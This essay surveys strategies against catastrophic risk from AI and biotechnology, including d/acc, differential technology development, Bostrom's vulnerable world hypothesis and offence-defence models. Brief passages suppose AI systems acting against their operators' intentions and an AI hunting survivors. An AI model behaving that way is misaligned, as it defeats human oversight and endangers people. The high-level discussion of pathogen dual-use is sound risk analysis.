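# Defence and Cooperation as a Strategy Against Catastrophic Risk from AI and Biotechnology

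## What is the strategy of defence and cooperation?

The strategy of defence and cooperation is a proposal for living with technologies powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Its supporters want people to build protection faster than threats grow, and states to work together on the protection that no country can provide alone. They propose this as an alternative to banning the technologies, monitoring everyone who might misuse them, or leaving one power in control. In this debate, a catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a large share of humanity or wrecks civilisation for a long time.

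Most of the worry is about biotechnology and artificial intelligence (AI). Pathogens copy themselves, so a small group that engineered one could harm far more people than it could reach directly. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, pointed out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) that a customer could already design a genetic sequence, order it from a laboratory and receive it within five days. AI may let people without expert skills do what experts can, and it may let a government control a whole population with very few staff. There could also be a loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can readily stop them.

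### The argument in five premises

Several writers supply parts of the case for defence and cooperation. Assembled, it runs as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities will spread.
2. For most of them an adequate defence exists, in the sense that people could build something that keeps the harm well short of catastrophe.
3. People can build that defence and bring it into use in time.
4. States can cooperate on what none of them can secure alone.
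5. The alternatives cost more or carry catastrophic risks of their own.

A society that accepts all five claims should put its main effort into defence and cooperation. The claims about feasibility, timing and cooperation must all be true, because a defence protects people only if it is actually in place. The claim about alternatives is comparative, so a defence that stops only some threats may still be the best choice if bans would stop fewer.

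The strongest version of the claim about spread is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture". Sandberg describes it in *Differential Technology Development* as the idea that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Sandberg supports this with an effect called the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a hundred well-meaning laboratories could each release a dangerous design, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly judging the release to be safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and this chance approaches certainty as the number of laboratories grows.

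The strategy depends only on dangerous capabilities spreading within the decades that matter, not on the full conjecture. The evidence that they will is mixed. In Sandberg's survey of past bans, restrictions tended to hold, though never completely, where the technology needed large, expensive and visible facilities, where few people wanted it, or where one body could decide and enforce. They tended to fail where small teams could work cheaply and out of sight, where the incentives were strong, or where many parties had a say. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives an example of slow spread. The firm ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chip circuits, and he thinks rivals might need well over a decade to match it.

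Whether adequate defences exist is a harder question. One reason for pessimism, given in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), is that under light regulation defences would have to work in every relevant domain, against every weapon of mass destruction. The word "most" in the premise partly allows for this problem. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis depends on the exceptions. It holds that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless policing and global governance become far stronger.

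Even a workable defence can come too late. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom imagined tiny self-copying machines that are much easier to build than any system for stopping them, with the designs already on the internet. The time between the arrival of such a capability and an adequate defence is a window of vulnerability. In *d/acc* (2025), a sequel to his first essay, Buterin called an objection about timing the most compelling he had received. His critics granted that defences might be ready in half a century, but they expected AI with general human-level ability in about three years and superintelligence three years after that. In reply, he proposed legal liability and, if that proved too weak, a temporary cut in the world's computing power.

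As for cooperation, Bostrom called the reduction of existential risk a global public good. Its benefits reach people who did not contribute to it, so each country has a reason to leave the effort to others. He added that one reckless country can undo the restraint of all the rest. A country also cannot protect itself simply by closing its borders. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how different regions would fare in nuclear war, pandemics, large cyberattacks and other disasters, identifies no place on Earth that is resilient to all of them. Australia does best overall, but even it would depend on continued trade and international cooperation. This shows that states need to cooperate, but the premise that they can do so requires separate evidence.

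### The rival strategies

Four alternatives compete with defence and cooperation:

- Restriction or pause: governments ban a dangerous technology, or halt its development until they know how to make it safe.
- Universal surveillance: authorities monitor everyone closely enough to catch preparations for mass harm.
- Dominance by one coalition: a state, company or alliance gains a decisive lead and uses it to keep the technology from everyone else.
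- Undirected acceleration: people develop technology of every kind as fast as they can, expecting the benefits to outrun the dangers.

Buterin's first argument against restriction is that losing a decade of progress would mean many deaths, since better food, sanitation and medicine raised life expectancy over the last century far more than wars and famines lowered it. He also thinks a general slowdown is unstable because whoever cheats most gets ahead, though he counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far. Nielsen objects that writers in this tradition dismiss bans too quickly. He compares bans to locks, which people sensibly fit even though they don't stop a determined burglar. How well this analogy holds depends on how much harm a single breach would do. Bostrom had already made that distinction in *Existential Risks*, where he accepted imperfect regulation of chemicals that destroy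 ozone but not of machines that could copy themselves across the natural environment.

Buterin argues against surveillance and dominance on the grounds that the central authority is often itself the source of danger. His examples include the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. He also ran nine small online polls asking whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed by ten years or monopolised by a single body. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. However, people who answer a cryptocurrency founder's polls are not a representative sample of the public, and the polls did not offer defence as an option, so the results support a pause, if anything, rather than defence.

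A more formal argument for undirected acceleration comes from the model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), in which large organisations work at the scientific frontier and provide safety, while attackers are small organisations that lag T years behind. If science grows at a rate g, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability rises in proportion to (1 + g)ᵀ. With a ten-year lag, growth of 2% a year multiplies this ratio by 1.22, and growth of 4% multiplies it by 1.48. Faster science therefore helps the defender, even if it produces more offensive than defensive technology. AI weakens this effect if it gives small groups immediate access to a share of the newest capabilities. If that share is one half, the two multipliers fall to 1.10 and 1.19. Faster growth also doesn't help the defender against a hostile state or an AI system at the frontier, because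 T is then zero.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Unlike supporters of undirected acceleration, supporters of defence and cooperation want to choose which technologies come first. Sandberg sees forerunners in the Mohists, the followers of Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours. They also developed and spread defensive warfare techniques and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

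Bostrom gave the idea its modern name, "differential technological development", in *Existential Risks*. He thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential probably could not be prevented, but that people could influence the speed and perhaps the order in which technologies were developed. In biology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay the agents of biological warfare. The same paper recommended surveillance technology and, as a last resort, pre-emptive force against a country that refused to regulate. Many later supporters of defence hope to make these last two measures unnecessary.

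Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators. They presented it as one perspective among several, not a replacement for wider governance of innovation. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. The approach works through three mechanisms.

One way to reduce technological risk is to delay or halt the technologies that raise it. Another is to advance protective technologies, which Sandberg sorts into two kinds. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, like the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Defensive technologies, in his narrower sense, reduce the damage without changing the dangerous technology. For example, researchers can foresee that quantum computers will break most existing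 codes, and they are racing to replace those codes first with encryption that can withstand them. But protective technologies can meet resistance from the people meant to use them. The military resented the nuclear locks, and according to one account that Sandberg cites, officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

The remaining mechanism is substitution, in which a safer technology does the same job as a risky one. Solar power is the best-documented case. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings bring it down to roughly 11% of its starting level (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). Public and private funders stayed interested for decades and paid for the early years, when solar power was uncompetitive. Sandberg prefers this example to the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, which also sped technology up but used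 a noticeable part of a superpower's budget.

Advancing protection has a political advantage over delay, which needs nearly everyone to agree. The unilateralist's curse works in reverse for a beneficial project, which can still go ahead even if ninety-nine out of a hundred funders wrongly turn it down.

All three mechanisms require somebody to distinguish risky technologies from protective ones in advance, and people are often bad at this. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it for stealth aircraft. Nielsen thinks poor forecasting is only part of the problem, since informed people also disagree about the same technology. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hastening, because it could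 help against other dangers. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class it as protective, though he finds it at least plausible that reducing other risks will require it. The category is still useful, since fire-retardant building materials and safer aircraft clearly belong in it. But the label becomes less reliable the further ahead one looks, and Nielsen wants independent assessors to revisit it regularly.

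### d/acc and its four fields

Buterin turned this academic principle into a programme for people building technology. He wrote *My techno-optimism* in November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for technology and markets. "Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, was also gaining followers at the time. Buterin shared much of their enthusiasm but held that the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He described it to effective altruists as a re-branding of differential technology development, with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

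He divides defence into four fields. In large-scale physical defence, he ranks resilient infrastructure above missile shields because he expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains rather than blast or radiation. Tools that let people live without long supply chains would help, and they are of little use to an attacker. Biological defence covers clean indoor air, germ-killing ultraviolet light, cheap tests and vaccines that people around the world could make locally. The aim is to have a vaccine widely available within a month of the start of an outbreak.

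The other two fields concern computers and communication, and Buterin separates them by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. In cyber defence they can agree, for example, that someone who breaks into a digital wallet is a thief. Tools in this field include hardened operating systems, secure chips, and cryptographic proofs that let people show, say, their citizenship without revealing their names. In information defence, which covers problems such as misinformation, people dispute who the attacker is. Buterin's favourite tool there is Community Notes, a feature of X (formerly Twitter) that displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve. He admits that it is a stretch to call some of these tools defence, since they mainly help well-meaning people reach agreement.

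Buterin gives two reasons for adding "decentralised and democratic". The first is that easy defence protects free societies, he argues, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a strong ruler. Switzerland's mountains helped it keep a government that leaves most power to its cantons, while the open Eurasian steppe produced no such government. The second is that decentralisation guards against abuse of power by the protectors. Distance and limited attention used to restrict what a despot could control, and AI could remove both limits. He complained that too many plans for saving the world involve giving a small group extreme and opaque power and hoping that the group will use it wisely.

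In the 2025 essay he tests the combination by removing one part at a time. Without the preference for defence, decentralised technology leaves a constant danger of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and then keeps power. Without decentralisation, the central authority becomes the threat. Without acceleration, society loses the benefits of growth and people who break the rules gain an advantage.

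The reasoning is coherent, but the evidence for it is thin. A few mountain and steppe societies illustrate a link between terrain and freedom but don't test it. The programme's openness is also in tension with its defensive aim, because it spreads knowledge to attackers as well as defenders. Balvi, a biodefence fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall, requires the projects it supports to be open source. That seems safe for air filters but less clearly safe for every vaccine design tool. The d/acc strategy also doesn't remove the need for international agreement. Buterin credits the Montreal Protocol with the recovery of the ozone layer, but his distrust of central power leaves it unclear who would organise the next such treaty.

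### Three layers of defence

Buterin groups defences by the kind of threat, while *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) groups them by the stage at which they work. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps one that has started from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or ruling out long-term recovery. For an engineered virus, prevention might consist of checks on who can order dangerous DNA, response of rapid detection and vaccines, and resilience of self-sufficient refuges.

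To cause extinction, a threat has to get through all three. Its probability of doing so, p, is therefore a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the threat causes a catastrophe, g the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, and e the probability that the global catastrophe ends in extinction. With made-up values of 10%, 20% and 5%, the probability of extinction is 0.1%. Halving any one factor, by improving its layer of defence, would halve this to 0.05%.

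Planners should therefore compare proportional changes. With these numbers, taking one percentage point off c lowers the total from 0.1% to 0.09%, while taking one point off e lowers it to 0.08%, because e is smaller and a point is a larger share of it. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recommend asking which factor people can afford to halve the most times. Once a large asteroid has struck, g is close to 100% and hard to change, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids beforehand and to food supplies for afterwards. Where every layer has a fair chance of working, returns diminish as spending on any one of them grows, so a large enough budget should cover all three, though a small one may be best spent on a single layer.

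The formula concerns extinction, a narrower outcome than catastrophe. On the same made-up numbers, the probability of a global catastrophe is 10% × 20%, or 2%, which is twenty times the extinction figure, and refuges that save a remnant of humanity do not lower it. The distinction matters because the extinction figure is also less certain. According to *Extinction of the human species*, it is unclear how plausible nuclear war or pandemics are as causes of extinction, yet their likelihood and scale strongly justify efforts to prevent them. Resilience in the everyday sense is the capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover, and it has to take effect much earlier than the third layer does.

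The halving rule also assumes that changing one layer doesn't affect the others. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold, since travel restrictions that slow a pandemic might also slow research on a treatment. The assumption is even less likely to hold against an intelligent adversary. Unlike a virus, a human group or an AI system intent on killing everyone could search for survivors in the shelter, anticipate their plans and act against them.

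## Could there be a technology that no defence can meet?

For some technologies, an effective defence might be impossible or take too long to build. Bostrom examined such technologies in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. They can't put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

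Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion of today's 8.2 billion people) or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts for more than a decade. He set the threshold well below extinction because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic changes in government.

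The semi-anarchic default condition describes the present world order, and it has three features:

- Limited policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake.
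- Diverse motives: many people and states act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Easy nukes and other vulnerabilities

In his main example, Bostrom imagines that nuclear bombs had been easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb based on it turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom supposes that the bomb had needed only some glass, a metal object and a battery.

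In that world, Szilard could not keep the secret for long. His colleagues would not stop publishing unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the idea. Even if he persuaded the American government to ban nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would guess the reason, and scientists abroad would make the discovery independently. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might ban glass and seize batteries, but fragments of glass would remain everywhere. The story shows that the world's safety in the 1930s depended on a fact about nuclear materials that nobody had chosen or foreseen, though it isn't evidence that there is a technology no defence can meet.

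A vulnerability of this kind closes when people can affordably keep nuclear explosions from causing unacceptable damage. If no protective technology can do that, the world stays vulnerable for good, and Bostrom thinks that this may be true of nuclear weapons. He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | "Easy nukes" |
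| 2a | Powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk that its users do not recognise | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter |

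Protective technology has to do something different in each case. Against Type 1, it has to stop or blunt nearly every attack. Against Type 2a, it has to remove the reward for striking first, as nuclear-armed submarines did in the Cold War because an enemy could not expect to destroy them all. In the Type 2b example, cheap clean energy would help by making the harmless choice more attractive. Type 0 leaves no time for a response, so only investigation beforehand can help, and experts can get that wrong. In 1954, American scientists expected their Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one isotope of lithium.

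A Type 1 vulnerability depends on both how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world, so it might not count as vulnerable. The world would count as vulnerable if the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions.

Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. His reason is that nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone. That range spans about four orders of magnitude, and halving covers only 0.3 of one (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.3), or about 7.5% of the range. By the same reasoning, a defence that halves the deaths from each attack achieves little against weapons of unknown power, while one that cuts them a hundredfold covers half the range.

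Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He expects only limited help from the first two. Stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though he favours giving up particular lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium. A general solution would therefore need the other two, including near-universal surveillance to guard against the weapons that are easiest to make. He includes protective technology mainly as part of differential technological development, which he thinks can buy time but cannot solve cases in which destruction keeps the advantage even when technology has matured.

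### Tabarrok's antidotes

In 2022 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok replied that a technology's danger depends on which other technologies exist, so a ball in Bostrom's urn has no fixed colour. If people had already had cheap protection against nuclear explosions when someone discovered an easy way to make nuclear weapons, the discovery would not have created a vulnerability. Bostrom's own remark that vulnerabilities can close implies the same.

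Tabarrok then argues that a threat usually has several possible antidotes. Strict supervision of laboratories might stop bioterrorism, but so might cheap and effective vaccines, better protective equipment or improvements to the human immune system. He suggests defending against easy nukes with blast-resistant buildings, or with settlements so spread out that one explosion kills few people. Inventions not directly related to a threat can also help by making a society rich enough to afford protection.

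From this he infers that every black ball could have an antidote. He estimates that there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones, so he thinks there would almost certainly be a white ball to counter each black one. He adds that anyone who expects a technologically mature civilisation to be safe must already believe that some future technology neutralises every danger.

If he is right, people should draw more balls at once and draw them faster. Drawing several together raises the chance that an antidote arrives with its threat, and drawing faster shortens the wait for the antidote when the threat comes first. Suppose a threat is due in 10 years and its antidote in 30. Doubling the pace of all research brings them forward to 5 and 15 years, which cuts the gap from 20 years to 10.

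Tabarrok distrusts governments' attempts to identify black balls in advance. A ban on laser enrichment, for example, would constrain reactor-fuel companies more than states that want bombs. He also argues that Bostrom's global state would itself be a catastrophic risk.

The argument for drawing several balls together is strongest when the urn is small. If an urn contains only a black ball and its antidote, and people draw one at a time, the black ball comes first half the time. Drawing both together removes this risk. When people draw N balls from a larger urn in random batches of k, the chance that a given black ball and its antidote fall in the same batch is (k − 1)/(N − 1). With 100 balls and batches of ten, this is about 9%, and the black ball still comes first about 45% of the time. If a black ball destroyed civilisation as soon as it appeared without its antidote, drawing in batches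 from a large urn would seldom prevent this. Tabarrok's case therefore depends mainly on societies surviving for a while after a threat arrives.

It also depends on the antidotes existing, which his numbers don't establish. A vast supply of harmless inventions doesn't make it likely that one of them stops a particular weapon, because that depends on how the weapon works. Bostrom also leaves open whether mature technology would be safe. Bostrom's hypothesis could be true even if every black ball had an antidote, since it requires only that devastation become extremely likely at some point along the way.

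### How much does a shorter window help?

Suppose that an open window carries a constant hazard of h per year and lasts for L years. The probability of a catastrophe before it closes is then:

P = 1 − e^(−hL)

At a hazard of 2% a year, shortening the window from 20 years to 5 cuts the probability of catastrophe from 33% to 9.5%. But research that brings the antidote forward may also make the dangerous capability stronger or available to more people. If a fourfold acceleration also quadruples the hazard, to 8% a year, the probability over the 5-year window is 33% again. The probability depends only on hL, the hazard multiplied by the length of the window, so acceleration helps when it shortens the window by a larger factor than it raises the hazard.

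An antidote must also reach the people who need it, and faster research may do little to speed that up. If the 20 years consist of 15 years of research and 5 of deployment, and only the research speeds up fourfold, the window lasts 8.75 years. The probability is then 16% at an unchanged hazard of 2%, and 30% if the hazard doubles. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, expects superintelligent AI to create this kind of lag because it could greatly speed up the discovery of threats. He argues that protection often needs a coordinated response from the whole of society, which can happen only as fast as institutions act.

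If no defence is possible, the period of vulnerability never ends. Accelerating research cannot shorten that period, so the only way to reduce the risk is to lower the annual hazard through control of materials, policing or some other restriction. At a constant hazard of 2% a year, the probability of a catastrophe within a century is 86%, and it approaches certainty over longer periods.

### Does growth buy safety?

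Economics offers a more exact version of Tabarrok's point about wealth. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models the chance that humanity ever suffers extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, a much higher threshold than Bostrom's. In the model's simplest version, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Faster progress takes humanity through the same levels in less time, so total risk falls, provided that the hazard eventually declines towards zero quickly enough. Halting progress permanently makes catastrophe inevitable, because even a small yearly hazard eventually causes one if it never falls. But this version gives no reason to expect the hazard to decline.

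A second version supplies the reason by adding a planner, who divides the economy's capacity, A, between consumption and safety. If the planner allows a fraction x for consumption, the yearly hazard is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄ is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly giving up consumption lowers it. While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. This rise and fall is called an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with pollution that first worsens and then improves as countries develop.

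In their worked example, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in roughly 25 years. Humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by only about 0.7 percentage points. Their parameters also imply that in the long run the hazard falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. They chose some of these values to make the curve easy to see, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

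The result requires β to be larger than α, which means that a society that held its consumption constant and spent all further growth on safety would become steadily safer. If β is not larger, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero. The model therefore assumes that people can always buy more protection, so it is not evidence that adequate defences exist. The result also requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough as people grow richer. If it doesn't, the planner still spends on safety, but the hazard declines too slowly for humanity to survive indefinitely.

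The benefit of acceleration can fail in other ways even if both of these conditions hold:

- Uneven progress: if growth speeds up the dangers while safety measures keep to their old timetable, acceleration can turn a survivable future into certain catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that promoting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than a change in the speed of all research would.
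- Danger in the act of discovery: if each risky experiment carries the same chance of disaster whenever it happens, doing the experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article in a business newsletter, quotes a later version of the paper on a worse case, in which running many experiments at once raises the hazard more than proportionally. Faster growth then increases this kind of risk.
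- Rivalry: real governments compete, whereas the model has a single planner. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, a commenter called Carl objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on war and dangerous technology however rich countries become.

In the early version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner also warned that people may be unable to avert a catastrophe if risk grows strongly with the scale of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

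A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation, but it doesn't show that the world should grow faster than it does now, because a positive rate can be lower than the current one. It also doesn't rule out delaying one especially dangerous technology while the rest of the economy grows.

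### How vulnerable is the world?

Nielsen thinks we should ask how vulnerable the world is, given its technologies and institutions at a particular time, instead of whether Bostrom's hypothesis is true or false. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He believes that by 2026 bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller groups to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources.

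The worst technologies would be "recipes for ruin", which Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, defines as simple, easily executed and immensely destructive recipes that are nearly impossible to govern. They could end humanity or at least do catastrophic damage to the world. Whether such recipes exist depends on the world around them as well as on physics, so people can sometimes make a recipe less ruinous by changing that world. For example, a molecule's power to cause a pandemic depends on the immune systems it meets, and fire is easier to deal with where people have fire-retardant materials and fire brigades.

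His other main claim, which is less encouraging for defenders, is that a deep enough understanding of reality is inherently dual use, serving both protection and attack. Gene therapists want viruses that evade the immune system, because the body would otherwise destroy the treatment. The same understanding could help somebody design a more dangerous pathogen. Quantum mechanics contributed to semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. If Nielsen is right, Tabarrok's advice to draw more balls carries a risk, because research that produces an antidote can also produce the threat. An air filter, however, protects people without teaching an attacker much, whereas a general model of how viruses work could help both sides. Nielsen calls the pattern a heuristic and regards the balance of good and harm as an empirical question.

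### What evidence could bear on the question?

No experiment can directly test the hypothesis, because it concerns technologies that nobody has invented. The long record without a black ball is only partly reassuring. Suppose that people have made n inventions without devastation, and that before they began, every possible share of black balls seemed equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next n inventions also contain no black ball is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or about one half. Someone who initially thought black balls were rare would calculate a higher chance. But the calculation also assumes that future inventions resemble past ones, and genetic engineering has little in common with most past inventions.

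A related argument is that if there were an easy way to cause a catastrophe, it would already have happened naturally. Nielsen replies that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while people who understand the subject can search directly for dangerous ones. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they learned enough chemistry, they could start one that spread across the planet. He checked this scenario only roughly, but it shows how a civilisation could be unaware of a threat it had no defence against.

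Trends would be more useful evidence. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do ever more damage, and has yet to see a data series that shows it for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. Asking for such data is reasonable, because growing vulnerability should show up in it. But the lack of a trend would be weak evidence against the possibility of a weapon that kills a billion people the first time it works.

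Researchers can estimate what protection against known threats would cost. Nielsen, crediting the researcher Carl Shulman, writes that laboratory space built to contain dangerous pathogens costs only a small multiple of San Francisco property, with both very roughly in the range of $1,000 per square foot. A rich society might therefore be able to secure its buildings against disease if the danger became severe enough. This rough estimate doesn't show that poorer countries could afford the same protection, or that anyone could build it quickly. But the case for defence needs evidence like this, about a particular threat and a particular way of stopping it.

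Such estimates cannot prove that every future threat can be defended against, however many of them succeed. One clear example of a recipe for ruin would prove that some threats can't be, but a scientist who found one might have to reveal it to convince anyone else. Nielsen admits that he finds the puzzle extraordinarily seductive, and he thinks scientists ought to resist it.

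## When does technology favour the defender?

A society can keep protecting itself against a threat only if protection is affordable compared with attack. The offence-defence balance measures this as the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar an attacker spends. The idea comes from the study of war, where *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) compared the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 million to overcome a $1 million defence, the defender needs only about 33 cents to offset each dollar of attack.

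The ratio doesn't measure which side is stronger or predict who will win. An attacker with $10 million would still overcome that $1 million defence, even though defence is cheaper than attack. The ratio also doesn't predict how many people will die. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter an attack. They do worst when offence has an intermediate advantage, because they arm heavily and fight large wars. When offence has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and less destructive.

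The offence-defence balance also differs between kinds of attack. A country might be able to stop an invasion cheaply but find it expensive to stop theft of its data. Writers on cyber conflict also use the term to mean the extent of the damage or the difficulty of an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that judging which side is ahead overall is probably not very useful, since the aim is to help defenders either way.

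Even with a cost ratio, it is also still difficult to sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. Nielsen noted in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) that many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive.

### How the balance changes with investment

The $3 million example relies on the unstated assumption that $6 million would be just enough to overcome a $2 million defence. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and attacks on software, and found that in both cases the spending ratio an attacker needs changes as both sides invest more. The extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

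For example, an invader can go round a wall that covers half a border, so building the second half adds far more protection than building the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly, it seems, because of the cost, and the German army took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would plausibly have done better if it and Germany had each had twice the resources.

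Their invasion model formalises this reasoning. Suppose a border has ten points where an army could attack, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fight at each. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength there, and it loses twice the defender's strength in doing so.

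Even when the two armies are equal, their size affects whether the attacker can break through. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point, and the attacker loses 0.2 of a unit and gets 0.8 through. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units get through. With four, the figure falls to 0.8, and with five the attacker cannot break through anywhere, because the defender has half a unit at every point.

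### A worked example from software

Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in the search for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the developers and users don't know about. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each find any given flaw with probability x. The attacker can exploit a flaw only if the defender has missed it, so the average number of exploitable flaws is:

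100 × x × (1 − x)

This gives 9 flaws when x is 0.1, 25 when it is 0.5 and 9 again when it is 0.9. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, so of the ten the attacker finds on average, the defender has found only one. This is why the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws. At high effort the attacker finds more flaws than at low effort, but the defender has already found nearly all of them.

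The ratio of the defender's effort to the attacker's also rises and then falls. To find one usable flaw on average, the attacker must find about 1.1 flaws if the defender has found 10, two if the defender has found 50, and ten if the defender has found 90. The ratio is therefore 9, then 25, then 9.

However, the average number of exploitable flaws can be a misleading measure of safety. If a single flaw is enough to cause a disaster, the defender needs to know the chance that the attacker has at least one:

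| Share of flaws each side finds | Exploitable flaws, on average | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 99% | about 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | about 0.1 | about 10% |

By this measure, the defender is hardly any safer at 90% than at 50%. The defender does have an advantage in the long run, but against the worst attacks it appears only when the search is almost complete.

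The example also assumes that both sides put in equal effort. If each finds 40% of the flaws, 24 are exploitable. If only the attacker's share doubles to 80%, that number rises to 48, but if both shares double, it falls to 16. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a similar result for a system in which new flaws keep appearing. Successful exploits rise disproportionately when AI speeds up only the attackers' side fourfold. We can't assume that effort will be equal. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that a favourable balance helps companies only if they invest in defence.

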